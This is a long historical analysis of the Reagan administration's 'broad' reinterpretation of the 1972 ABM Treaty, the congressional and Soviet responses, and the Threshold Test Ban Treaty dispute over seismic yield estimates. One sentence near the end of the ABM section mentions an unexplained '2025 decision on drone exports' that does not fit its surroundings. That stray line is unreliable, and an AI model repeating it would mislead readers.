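### What the Soviet negotiators accepted

Third, Sofaer argued that a treaty binds a party only to what both sides accepted. He told a House subcommittee that the American negotiators "failed to obtain the ban they sought" and that the United States could never have enforced it against Moscow. Irish reasoned that if the two sides had understood the text differently, each owed the other only the minimum on which they agreed, which was a ban on deployment.

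The principle is sound, but the negotiating record does not support Sofaer's use of it. In August 1971 the American delegation proposed two separate paragraphs. The first would have banned the development, testing and deployment of mobile and space-based systems, including "other devices" that could do the work of the listed components. The second would have banned the deployment of such devices even at fixed sites. The Soviet objections concerned the second. For the first, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov suggested the phrase "ABM systems and their components", which he said made the reference to other devices unnecessary. On 15 September his American counterpart, Sidney Graybeal, asked what the new phrase covered. According to the American record, Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components".

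Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant only better versions of existing radars and rockets. That is possible, but the phrase "any type" suggests otherwise, and Graybeal later testified that Karpov had understood him.

The word "currently" has a similar history. In December 1971 Raymond Garthoff, another American negotiator, proposed a definition by function followed by a list of components. His Soviet counterpart wanted a connecting phrase such as "consisting of". Garthoff suggested putting "currently" before it, because both sides recognised that future systems were possible. The Soviet delegation accepted this the next day and called it a concession. McConnell's staff summary says that the Soviets agreed only after the Americans assured them that the two sides would deal separately with possible limits on future systems. That assurance is consistent with the narrow reading, because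 the two sides were still arguing over deployment at fixed sites.

Irish drew the opposite conclusion from the Soviet resistance, but he wrote while the record was still secret. The clause he quoted concerned deployment, so its rejection is weak evidence about testing in space. Sofaer was right that the Americans never obtained an explicit sentence applying Article V's ban to new technology. But the record contradicts his claim that the Soviets had not accepted a ban that covered it.

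Paul Nitze, by 1985 Reagan's adviser on arms control, was the only senior American negotiator to take Sofaer's side. He had still supported the narrow reading in a speech in May 1985. When the State Department sent Sofaer's study of the record to Congress in May 1987, Nitze told reporters that the Soviets "did not bind themselves to the narrow view", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

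### Ratification and thirteen years of practice

Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, relied heavily on what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972. At least one senator, James Buckley, had understood the treaty in the narrow sense. He cast one of the two votes against it and complained that Article V would prevent the United States from developing and testing a laser in space.

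Holmes and Weinrod quoted Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, who had told Congress in 1972 that the treaty would not permit the deployment of new kinds of systems. In the quoted passages, neither man said that the treaty also banned testing them. The passages fit either reading, since someone explaining the rule on deployment need not mention tests in orbit. Sofaer at first claimed that the ratification record supported his reading, but he later withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff.

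From 1972 until 1985, both countries kept their tests within the narrow reading. The 1979 to 1985 editions of the Arms Control Impact Statements, which the president sent to Congress each year, applied the ban on space-based systems to directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Sofaer acknowledged that the American position in talks with Moscow had been consistent with the narrow reading from 1973 to 1985. The Soviet official Karpov said in 1976 that "currently" had been an appropriate word in the ABM Treaty because the treaty had no time limit. Irish objected that Moscow had hardly spoken about the question in public before 1985 and that American officials had once disagreed about it. The lack of Soviet public statements somewhat weakens the argument that practice supported the narrow reading, but Irish cited no test or Soviet statement that contradicted that reading.

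Under the Vienna Convention rules, the parties' shared practice is part of the main evidence of a treaty's meaning, while the negotiating record is supplementary. The administration examined the negotiating record first. In February 1987, Sofaer told the White House staff in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that the legal work was "substantially advanced, but still incomplete". His study of the parties' conduct since 1972 was unfinished, although the administration had been calling the broad reading "fully justified" for sixteen months.

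The narrow reading is the better one, though Irish's article shows that a competent lawyer could reach the other conclusion from the published text.

### October 1985

The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* had already claimed publicly, in April 1985, that the text was ambiguous. Inside the government, the new reading came from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence. Sofaer studied the question for about two and a half weeks and consulted only one of the treaty's negotiators, Nitze.

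On 4 October senior officials discussed his analysis. Nitze believed that they had made no final decision. Two days later the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty's terms were "very explicit" and that it "approved and authorized" the testing and development of weapons based on new physical concepts. He added that "only deployment is foreclosed".

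The next day Nitze, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, reminded McFarlane that until the broadcast the government had told Congress and the allies that Article V applied to ABM components whatever physical principles they used. Nitze thought the legal question was ambiguous, with lawyers on both sides. He mainly argued that the narrow reading was enough for the planned five-year research programme, even if Congress paid for all $26 billion of it. He saw no need to provoke a dispute over a freedom that the programme would not use for some time.

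Nitze also warned that reading Agreed Statement D in isolation could weaken an American complaint against the Soviet Union. The United States accused Moscow of violating the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Moscow relied on Agreed Statement F, which made an exception for radars that track objects in space. The American accusation depended on reading that exception in light of the whole treaty. If Washington read Statement D apart from the other articles, Moscow could do the same with Statement F.

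On 11 October Reagan met his advisers for an hour. McFarlane's briefing note for the meeting, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1985), said that the interpretation "came to light" while officials were studying the treaty and its record to determine the limits on SDI. Press reports cited by Irish described a fierce argument in which Secretary of State George Shultz hinted that he might resign. The State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, a collection of documents from the period, mentions handwritten notes of the meeting but no minutes.

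Reagan signed a directive the same day, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). It described the earlier American claims about new technology as "our hopes for what could result from the Treaty", which the Soviet negotiators had resisted. Reagan judged a broader interpretation "fully justified". But he said SDI could reach its goals under the restrictive interpretation if it got the money it needed, which made the question of where the limits lay "moot". He reserved the right to reconsider later.

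On 14 October, Shultz announced that American tests would follow the narrow reading, while the government maintained that it was entitled to the broad one. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* attributes the announcement to criticism from NATO allies, although the directive shows that Reagan had made the decision three days earlier.

By asserting the broad reading without testing under it, the administration could put a legal claim on record without carrying out a test that Moscow could call a violation. The claim also gave the White House leverage over Congress. Irish reports that, in the 1986 Arms Control Impact Statement, the administration threatened to move to the broad reading unless Congress approved the requested SDI budget. A state that adopts a new reading because its legislature has cut funding is treating the treaty's meaning as a matter of policy.

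But the new reading also gave the Soviets more freedom. When asked whether they could now develop and test such weapons, Perle answered, "That's correct". The Soviet government rejected the new reading and did not use that freedom.

The timing is puzzling because no SDI project was due to go beyond research until the early 1990s. Irish thought the Pentagon wanted to prevent Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at his first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva that November. A letter from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, which appeared in the press just before the summit, urged Reagan not to make that commitment. Reagan later gave a simpler reason. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes him as saying that, as SDI advanced, the narrow interpretation "could interfere with and set us back".

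The United States could have left the treaty on six months' notice. Irish considered withdrawal politically unpalatable because this was the only arms control treaty in full force between the United States and the Soviet Union. The broad reading offered the United States freedom to test while keeping the limits on Soviet deployment. This fits the prediction that states reinterpret agreements when they would lose much by leaving, though the obstacle to leaving here was more political than legal.

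### Broader than the broad interpretation

By early 1987 the Pentagon wanted to use the broad reading. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, officials asked Reagan to restructure SDI around it at once. The department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show Weinberger complaining at another meeting that a planned space experiment, Delta 181, had been designed as an interception and was now "redesigned to miss".

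He wanted to test a rocket rather than a laser. It would be fired from a satellite and destroy its target by impact. This created a problem for the administration's lawyers because Article II lists interceptor missiles. If the rocket was an ordinary ABM interceptor, Article V banned the test under either reading.

In March 1987 Nitze's *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* outlined for Shultz the argument needed to justify the test. The lawyers had to say that the rocket used other physical principles because it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light rather than radar. But the United States was developing an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody claimed then that it was exempt. The lawyers also had to treat the whole rocket as new because its guidance was new. The two governments had discussed such "hybrid" components in the Consultative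 Commission in 1977 without reaching a conclusion.

If the lawyers had shown that the rocket was not an ABM interceptor under Article II, it might still have violated Article VI, which forbade the parties to give ABM capabilities to other missiles. The lawyers also needed an exemption for the launcher. They proposed to call it a hybrid because it carried a new kind of sensor, although the designers had put the sensor there only for convenience.

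Nitze wrote that some officials therefore suggested "an interpretation broader than the broad interpretation". Under this reading, if any one component of a system used new principles, every other component would count as new too, and Agreed Statement D would be the only limit on the entire system. Nitze tested this by imagining that the Soviets fitted a new guidance device to Galosh, the missile defence around Moscow, and then claimed that the treaty's other limits no longer applied to any part of it. He thought it was common sense that the United States would not accept this.

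The Pentagon kept pressing. In a 1987 letter that the State Department later published, Weinberger said he had no doubt that the kinetic weapons were exotic, and asked for a formal opinion from Sofaer to that effect. On 4 December the National Security Council staff ordered one, with a deadline of 15 January 1988. Sofaer told Shultz in *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* that the purpose was to justify requests for testing money in the next budget. The administration had developed the broad reading for lasers and particle beams, but rockets turned out to be closer to a test, so it needed a further reading to cover them.

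### How the drafting made room for it

Nitze recalled that the negotiators wanted to protect the treaty against future technologies but could not define them because they did not know what they would be. They did not need to, because Article II already had a definition by function, which works even for weapons that nobody has invented. The problem was that the article tied this definition to a list of current technology. Garthoff added "currently" before "consisting of" to keep the definition open, but thirteen years later Sofaer used the phrase to argue that the definition covered only the listed technology. Irish suggested wording that would have prevented this, such as any system with that function "whether based on current or new physical principles or technologies". Even "including" would have been safer than "currently consisting of".

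The negotiators also put their only express rule about new technology in a side statement, and tied it to Article III. They wrote no matching statement for Article V, and Rhinelander admitted that the United States had never asked for one. Yet they did clarify Article V on other points. Agreed Statement E extended it to interceptors that carry more than one independently guided warhead, and in a separate common understanding the Soviets confirmed that the ban on mobile systems covered launchers and radars "which were not permanent fixed types". Given Karpov's answer to Graybeal, the most likely explanation is that the Americans thought they had settled the question of new technology and did not record the answer in a form that bound both sides.

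Statement D was ambiguous even on deployment. It says that limits on new systems would be subject to discussion and agreement, but it does not explicitly bar a party from deploying one if the talks fail. McConnell's staff supported the broad reading, but their summary warned that the Soviets might use the same sentence to claim a right to deploy new land-based systems after discussing them, without American consent.

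Karpov's answer survived only in classified American reports, which the Soviet delegation had never approved. During the negotiations, Nixon's instructions had prevented the American delegation from telling the Soviets which new technologies might be suitable for missile defence, because the United States had a secret laser programme. Sofaer maintained that the negotiating record nonetheless contained many references to lasers. The Reagan administration at first refused to let senators read that record. Irish had to rely on the treaty text and on what Sofaer and Rhinelander had told Congress. Outsiders could not compare the administration's account with the documents until 1987, when Sofaer and Nunn published long extracts.

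## How Congress, allies and Moscow answered, 1985 to 1993

The Reagan administration had not consulted Congress or its NATO allies before McFarlane announced the broad reading of the ABM Treaty on television on 6 October 1985. Objections began within days. The United States maintained this reading until 1993 but never carried out a test that only the broad reading would have allowed.

### The allies

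Many of NATO's European members opposed the new reading. They were not parties to the treaty, so they had no legal remedy, but Washington wanted their political support. On 14 October, Shultz promised the North Atlantic Assembly, a gathering of legislators from NATO countries, that American tests would stay within the narrow reading. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, attributes this retreat to dismay in Congress and among the allies, and to doubts inside the administration.

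The allies had won restraint in practice, but the administration kept its legal claim. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow 1989) reports that some allied governments later came to support the new reading, but its source is testimony by Perle, whose Pentagon office had produced that reading.

### Moscow and the Reykjavik summit

The Soviet government protested at once, so no one could claim that it had accepted the new reading by staying silent. On 19 October Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, called the American position a "deliberate deceit" in the newspaper *Pravda*. The quotation comes from *The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden, then a senator, and Ritch, a Senate committee official, who both took part in the fight against the new reading. Moscow also said that the American programme would violate the treaty if it went ahead. Despite these protests, the Pentagon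 began to call the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation" and told the Soviet delegation at the Geneva arms talks of this view.

Moscow could do more than protest, because it was also negotiating cuts in long-range nuclear weapons with Washington. It refused to conclude an agreement on those cuts unless the United States kept to the narrow reading. The link also made strategic sense, since a country with fewer missiles has more to fear from a defence against them.

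The dispute reached a crisis when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev proposed amending the treaty to limit SDI to laboratory research for ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported. Reagan refused, and the two leaders left without agreement on a wide range of arms control measures. When a reporter asked Shultz whether the United States had gone back to the broad reading, he answered that interpretation was not the issue, because Gorbachev wanted to change the treaty.

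He had a point, because even the narrow reading allowed some research outside the laboratory and tests of fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. Gorbachev was therefore asking for more than the treaty required under any reading. The newspaper went further and concluded that, by proposing changes, Gorbachev had "implicitly conceded" that the existing text would not stop the American programme. That does not follow, because a government may ask for a stricter rule when it no longer trusts its partner to obey the present one. Still, the inference is easy to draw, so a party that proposes new wording to stop a reinterpretation should say explicitly that it considers the old wording sufficient.

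In December 1987, while the ABM dispute remained open, the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated ground-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,500 miles. In September 1989 it also stopped demanding that the dispute be settled before it would sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which covered long-range weapons. It warned instead that it would treat an American violation of the narrow reading as grounds for leaving START. The warning used Soviet leverage better than the earlier demand, which had denied both countries an agreement over tests that the United States had not carried out. Under the warning, they would lose the agreement only if the tests took place.

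### The negotiators and the Nunn review

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in the ABM talks, publicly opposed the new reading from the start. In 1985 he told a Senate subcommittee that he supposed it was "an effort to amend the treaty unilaterally", now that Moscow clearly had no interest in loosening the limits. He and seven other members of the delegation signed a joint letter defending the narrow reading. Former President Nixon, whose administration had negotiated the treaty, later endorsed the narrow reading too.

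These negotiators' recollections mattered because Sofaer had built his case on what happened in the negotiations, though a negotiator's memory is weak evidence of what a treaty means. Graybeal was an especially useful witness because nobody could attribute his view to dislike of the programme. Koplow notes that he supported SDI and still rejected the new reading.

In Congress, Nunn and his fellow Democrat Carl Levin challenged Sofaer's account of the 1972 hearings and demanded the secret negotiating record. They gained influence in January 1987, when the Democrats took control of the Senate and Nunn became chairman of the Armed Services Committee. When press reports early that year suggested that the administration was about to expand its tests beyond what the narrow reading allowed, Nunn warned Reagan that this would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions".

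On 11, 12 and 13 March 1987, Nunn presented three reports to the Senate, covering what the Nixon administration had told senators in 1972, what the two countries had done since, and the negotiations themselves. He published a longer analysis in May. Nunn concluded that Sofaer was seriously mistaken on all three subjects. When Biden questioned Sofaer that spring about his errors on the 1972 hearings, Sofaer replied that "mistakes like this do happen".

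The review had no legal force, but it let other senators vote against the new reading without relying on the administration's description of the secret record.

### The limit on spending

Nunn and Levin next proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would bar any SDI test outside the narrow reading. Republicans delayed it with a long filibuster. Late in 1987 the two sides reached a compromise, which became section 225 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989.

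As Koplow explains, the compromise section let the Pentagon spend money only on SDI tests listed in a description the government had already published, and everyone agreed that those tests complied with the narrow reading. Because the section did not mention that reading, Reagan could sign the bill without giving up his legal position. Congress did not have to define an "ABM system", and officials only had to check the list to know whether the Pentagon could pay for a test.

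The spending limit also avoided the constitutional argument. In *The Senate's Pie-in-the-Sky Treaty Interpretation*, Block, Casey and Rivkin, three Justice Department lawyers writing in a personal capacity, insist that the Constitution gives the power to interpret treaties to the president alone. But they also list the "power of the purse" among Congress's checks on foreign policy. A president could have vetoed the limit only by vetoing the whole defence bill.

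Congress had to renew the temporary limit, and did so every year with much less controversy. The unresolved claim also hurt SDI. Harbour reports that in May 1988 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that no force acting on the programme was "more damaging or more insidious" than the debate over the two readings.

### The condition on the INF Treaty

A wider claim about presidential power lay behind the broad reading. In March 1987 Sofaer told two Senate committees that when the Senate consents to a treaty, "it is to the treaty that was made", whatever explanations it has received. He later accepted that a president had to respect what officials had told the Senate if the Senate had generally understood, clearly intended and relied on it. Opponents called his position the Sofaer Doctrine. The Foreign Relations Committee approved Biden's resolution rejecting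 the doctrine, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The INF Treaty gave the Senate a stronger position because Reagan needed its consent. In February 1988 leading Democrats asked for an assurance that no president would reinterpret the new treaty the way Reagan had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. Shultz replied that officials' testimony was "authoritative" and that the administration would keep to it, but he would not say that it bound future presidents. In March the White House counsel repeated Sofaer's three tests. To be safe under those tests, the Senate would have had to write every important explanation, perhaps hundreds of them, into its resolution of consent. Nunn said that treaties "so laden would sink under their own weight". The Senate would also have had to search the entire negotiating record for contradictions.

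The Senate instead adopted a single general condition, by 72 votes to 27, on 26 May 1988. Biden had proposed it, and the majority leader, Robert Byrd, had made small changes to it. The next day the Senate consented to the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

The full text, which Biden and Ritch print, requires the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent. That understanding rests first on the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and then on the "authoritative representations" that the president and his officials made to the Senate about the text's meaning. The government may not "agree to or adopt an interpretation" that departs from this understanding unless the Senate consents to a later treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a statute. Where the president and the Senate reached no common understanding,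 ordinary American law applies.

The condition governed only the president's conduct under US law, so it did not need Soviet consent, whereas a change to what the two countries owed each other would have. The Senate did not intend the government to communicate it officially to Moscow. The condition became domestic law when the president ratified the treaty, and a president who disliked it could decline to ratify.

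Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June. On 10 June, Reagan wrote to the Senate that he could not accept any reduction in the president's constitutional powers. Byrd answered that Reagan had accepted the Senate's condition when he exchanged the documents. Nunn added that a president could not change the condition with a letter, just as he could not change any other law that way. Unless the condition was unconstitutional, the senators were right, because Reagan had ratified the treaty with consent that the Senate had given only on that condition.

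The words "agree to" also cover a new reading that Washington and Moscow adopt together, so a president would need legislative approval even for a joint interpretation if it departed from the original understanding. That protects the Senate, but it would be a serious drawback in a treaty whose technical terms need frequent revision. The condition applied only to the INF Treaty and did not resolve the ABM dispute.

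### Whether a president may reread a treaty alone

Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, tried to settle the general question by separating what the United States owes another country from what a president owes the Senate. He argued that a treaty binds the two countries as they negotiated it, whatever American officials tell senators. But if the president and the Senate shared an interpretation when the Senate consented, that interpretation becomes "entrenched" in domestic law, and neither branch can change it alone. He compared the president to an agent who misdescribes a contract to his client. The other side is still entitled to the contract it signed, but the client has a complaint against the agent.

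Koplow's best point is that the Senate's consent would mean little if an administration could describe a strict treaty to win votes and later apply a loose one that the Senate never saw. He proposed weighing eight considerations rather than treating every statement at a hearing as law. They include what officials told the Senate, how the other party reads the treaty, what the parties have done since, and whether the new reading releases the country from an existing obligation.

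Sofaer had already given the executive's answer in a panel discussion, published as *The Treaty Power* (Koh, Nowak and colleagues 1988). He treated a treaty as a bargain with a foreign state, which takes no part in Senate hearings. In 1981, he recalled, an American negotiator told the Soviets that they had known of Smith's 1972 testimony on the meaning of "development" and had not objected. In Sofaer's paraphrase, the Soviet negotiator replied that his government had no reason to object to America's internal business, and that only the treaty and what the two sides had told each other could bind it. If that is right, a president held to a stricter understanding with the Senate must obey limits that do not bind the rival. This is Sofaer's strongest argument. Koplow accepted that such a mismatch could arise but thought the law did not require the two countries' obligations to match exactly.

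For the ABM Treaty, the mismatch was mostly hypothetical. The negotiating record suggests that the Soviets had accepted the ban on testing in space, and they kept to it. Sofaer had a stronger argument when he cited *Fourteen Diamond Rings v. United States*, a 1901 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Senate cannot change a treaty's meaning by passing a resolution after it has consented. That ruling counted against Biden's 1987 resolution on the ABM Treaty but not against the INF condition, because the Senate attached that condition when it consented.

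Other lawyers made further arguments for the president's side. Block and colleagues wanted the Senate to put any special understanding in its resolution of consent, so that the other country could accept it or object. This would have prevented the mismatch Sofaer feared, but it would also have led to the overloaded treaties that worried Nunn.

Rostow (1989), in *The Reinterpretation Debate and Constitutional Law*, argued that presidents reinterpret treaties every day, whenever they apply them to new facts. In 1793 President Washington proclaimed neutrality in the war between France and Britain, although the American alliance with France seemed, on a first reading, to rule that out. Congress supported him with a statute the next year. Rostow thought that a Congress that disagreed with a president's reading should also pass a statute, which the president could veto. He also doubted that the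 Senate had any clear understanding of the ABM Treaty in 1972 that could bind later presidents. He quoted Rhinelander, later a leading defender of the narrow reading, who told a meeting in 1973 that the treaty banned the deployment "(but not the development and testing)" of future systems. The remark is consistent with the narrow reading if Rhinelander meant fixed, land-based systems, but it still counts against the claim that the treaty's meaning was always plain.

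Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who spoke on the same panel as Sofaer, called reinterpretation "treatybending". He saw it as part of a longer trend of presidents taking over a process that the framers of the Constitution meant them to share. His other example was the US government's decision in April 1984 to modify its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, which reduced the chance that a court would judge American conduct.

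Koplow has the better argument where officials clearly explained a central obligation to the Senate. But Rostow is right that no rule can fix every detail, and Koplow's eight considerations leave much room for dispute about which details matter. No court resolved the question, and by 1989 Koplow described the result as an impasse.

### The return to the narrow reading

President George H. W. Bush kept the broad reading as the official position, again without testing under it. His administration also proposed amending the treaty to allow each side five or six defensive sites and hundreds more interceptors. It was thus seeking much of the freedom it wanted through a change that required Russian consent.

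The US position changed on 13 July 1993, when Thomas Graham, acting director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to Senator Claiborne Pell, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Graham wrote that the Clinton administration considered the narrow reading correct, so that neither country could develop, test or deploy mobile or space-based systems, "without regard to the technology utilized" (Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). Sofaer would have had no case if the negotiators had put that phrase in Article V in 1972.

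By 1993 Washington gave up little by making the concession, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and Washington had other priorities. The Clinton Administration's *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses* prioritised defences against shorter-range missiles and limited national missile defence to research and technology development. The administration also withdrew Bush's proposed amendments.

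The letter stated only one government's position, and the United States and Russia did not record the narrow reading in a new agreed statement, so a later president could have adopted a different reading. That would have been harder to defend, though, because both countries had publicly endorsed the narrow one. When President George W. Bush wanted a nationwide defence, he gave notice, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

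### Why no president used the broad reading

Immature technology largely explains why the United States kept to the narrow reading for the first eighteen months. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, testified that development could continue under that reading into the early 1990s, although Perle said that the limits might already be slowing progress. The lack of anything to test is not enough to explain US restraint after early 1987, when Weinberger began to press for wider tests.

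Allied pressure probably affected how quickly Reagan promised restraint in October 1985. But Nitze and Shultz were objecting inside the government the same week, and the surviving evidence does not show whose objections mattered most. The allies' influence is harder to see after that.

Soviet leverage had clear limits. At Reykjavik, Reagan gave up the prospect of large cuts in nuclear weapons rather than confine SDI to the laboratory. Washington may still have been discouraged from an actual test by the fear of losing START and the knowledge that Moscow could have claimed the same freedom.

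Of these constraints, only the spending limit could have stopped a president who had decided to go ahead. From late 1987 the Pentagon could not lawfully pay for the tests, whatever the president believed about the treaty. The administration requested a further opinion from Sofaer to help win testing money from Congress, which supports the view that the spending limit held it back. Reagan might never have approved a test anyway. Most likely, slow technology postponed his decision until Congress was ready to block the tests.

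That safeguard depended on an elected legislature that controlled the money, could question officials in public and, from 1987, had a majority opposed to the new reading. Not every party to an agreement has one. The Soviet Union had no independent committee that could cut off funds for the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Even in the United States, the safeguard works only when the government needs public money to act on its new reading. The 2025 decision on drone exports let private companies sell more abroad, so Congress had no testing budget to withhold.

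## Numerical limits and consultative commissions, 1972 to 2002

The broad reading of the ABM Treaty rested on the phrase "currently consisting of". A numerical limit seems to leave less room for that kind of argument. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two governments never disagreed about what 150 kilotons meant, but for most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

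### The 150-kiloton cap

The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. This cap barely affected the American weapons programme. It also did not take effect until the end of March 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads.

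A party could have escaped the cap by calling a large explosion peaceful, as India had described its own test less than seven weeks before the signing. The negotiators closed this loophole with a companion treaty in 1976, which applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each civil explosion. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, in what officials called the "whoops" clause.

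Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock they pass through, much as sound waves do to air. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the signal, correct it for the wave's period and the distance it has travelled, and take the logarithm. They average the results from many stations to get the explosion's magnitude, then convert magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known yield.

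The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, where the upper mantle is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a stronger signal than a Nevada explosion of the same size, and a formula fitted to the Nevada tests overestimated its yield. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US test on an Alaskan island.

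Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.0. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.07, so the yield is about 117 kilotons and the test is legal. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.57, or about 370 kilotons, almost two and a half times the limit. A slightly different Nevada formula in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives about 355 kilotons. The US government kept its constants secret, so these results show the size of the problem but are not the official estimates.

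Analysts who have only the Nevada formula can still use it if they first subtract a correction, known as the bias, from the Soviet magnitude. The result depends heavily on the size of the correction:

| Bias subtracted from 6.0 | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| None | 370 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 209 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 119 kilotons |

With a correction of 0.2, a legal test still looks like a clear violation.

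### "Likely" violations

The Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the limit as soon as it took effect. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. The centre's scientific panel then agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In 1977 the US government adopted a correction of about 0.2. Evernden and Marsh put the true bias for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45, using both the travel times of P waves and surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly weakens.

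The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposite view, arguing that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and had thereby turned violations of around 300 kilotons into legal tests. The correction did suit a government that wanted further agreements. But the Alaskan explosion had shown, nine years before the treaty existed, that a correction was needed, and that measurement involved no Soviet interest.

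From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations. The larger correction removes most of the evidence for these violations. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that small errors in the formula or differences in the rock explained the excess, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. Van der Vink and Paine found that all the Soviet results fell within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit. A few tests may still have slightly exceeded the limit, and the "whoops" clause might have covered some of them.

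Officials also misused the random error in the measurements. Seismologists described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in forty chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not count on an error in its favour. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency treated uncertainty about Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation. He told Congress that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were violating the treaty.

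The treaty's original protocol already contained a remedy. It required each country to hand over the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct site, which would have let the other side fit a formula to that site. But this requirement took effect only on ratification. Carter shelved the treaty because he wanted a complete test ban, and senators later hesitated to approve it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. So until June 1988, the United States lacked the data that would have eased those doubts.

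Van der Vink and Paine believe that the Reagan and Bush administrations prolonged the argument to put off a complete ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan with Soviet scientists. But in 1988 Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, gave a similar account of some officials' thinking.

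### Measuring together, 1988 to 1990

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the bomb's yield. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

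That year each government measured a nuclear test at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The *Washington Post* reported that the American cables in Nevada had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty, which was probably correct because the cable method had an error of about 30 per cent. But the United States was allowing for measurement error in its own test after refusing to do so for Soviet tests.

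In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol that provided for both methods, including seismic measurement of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. In February the administration had already softened its charge, telling Congress only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test was on 24 October, so nobody used the new protocol to measure a Soviet test.

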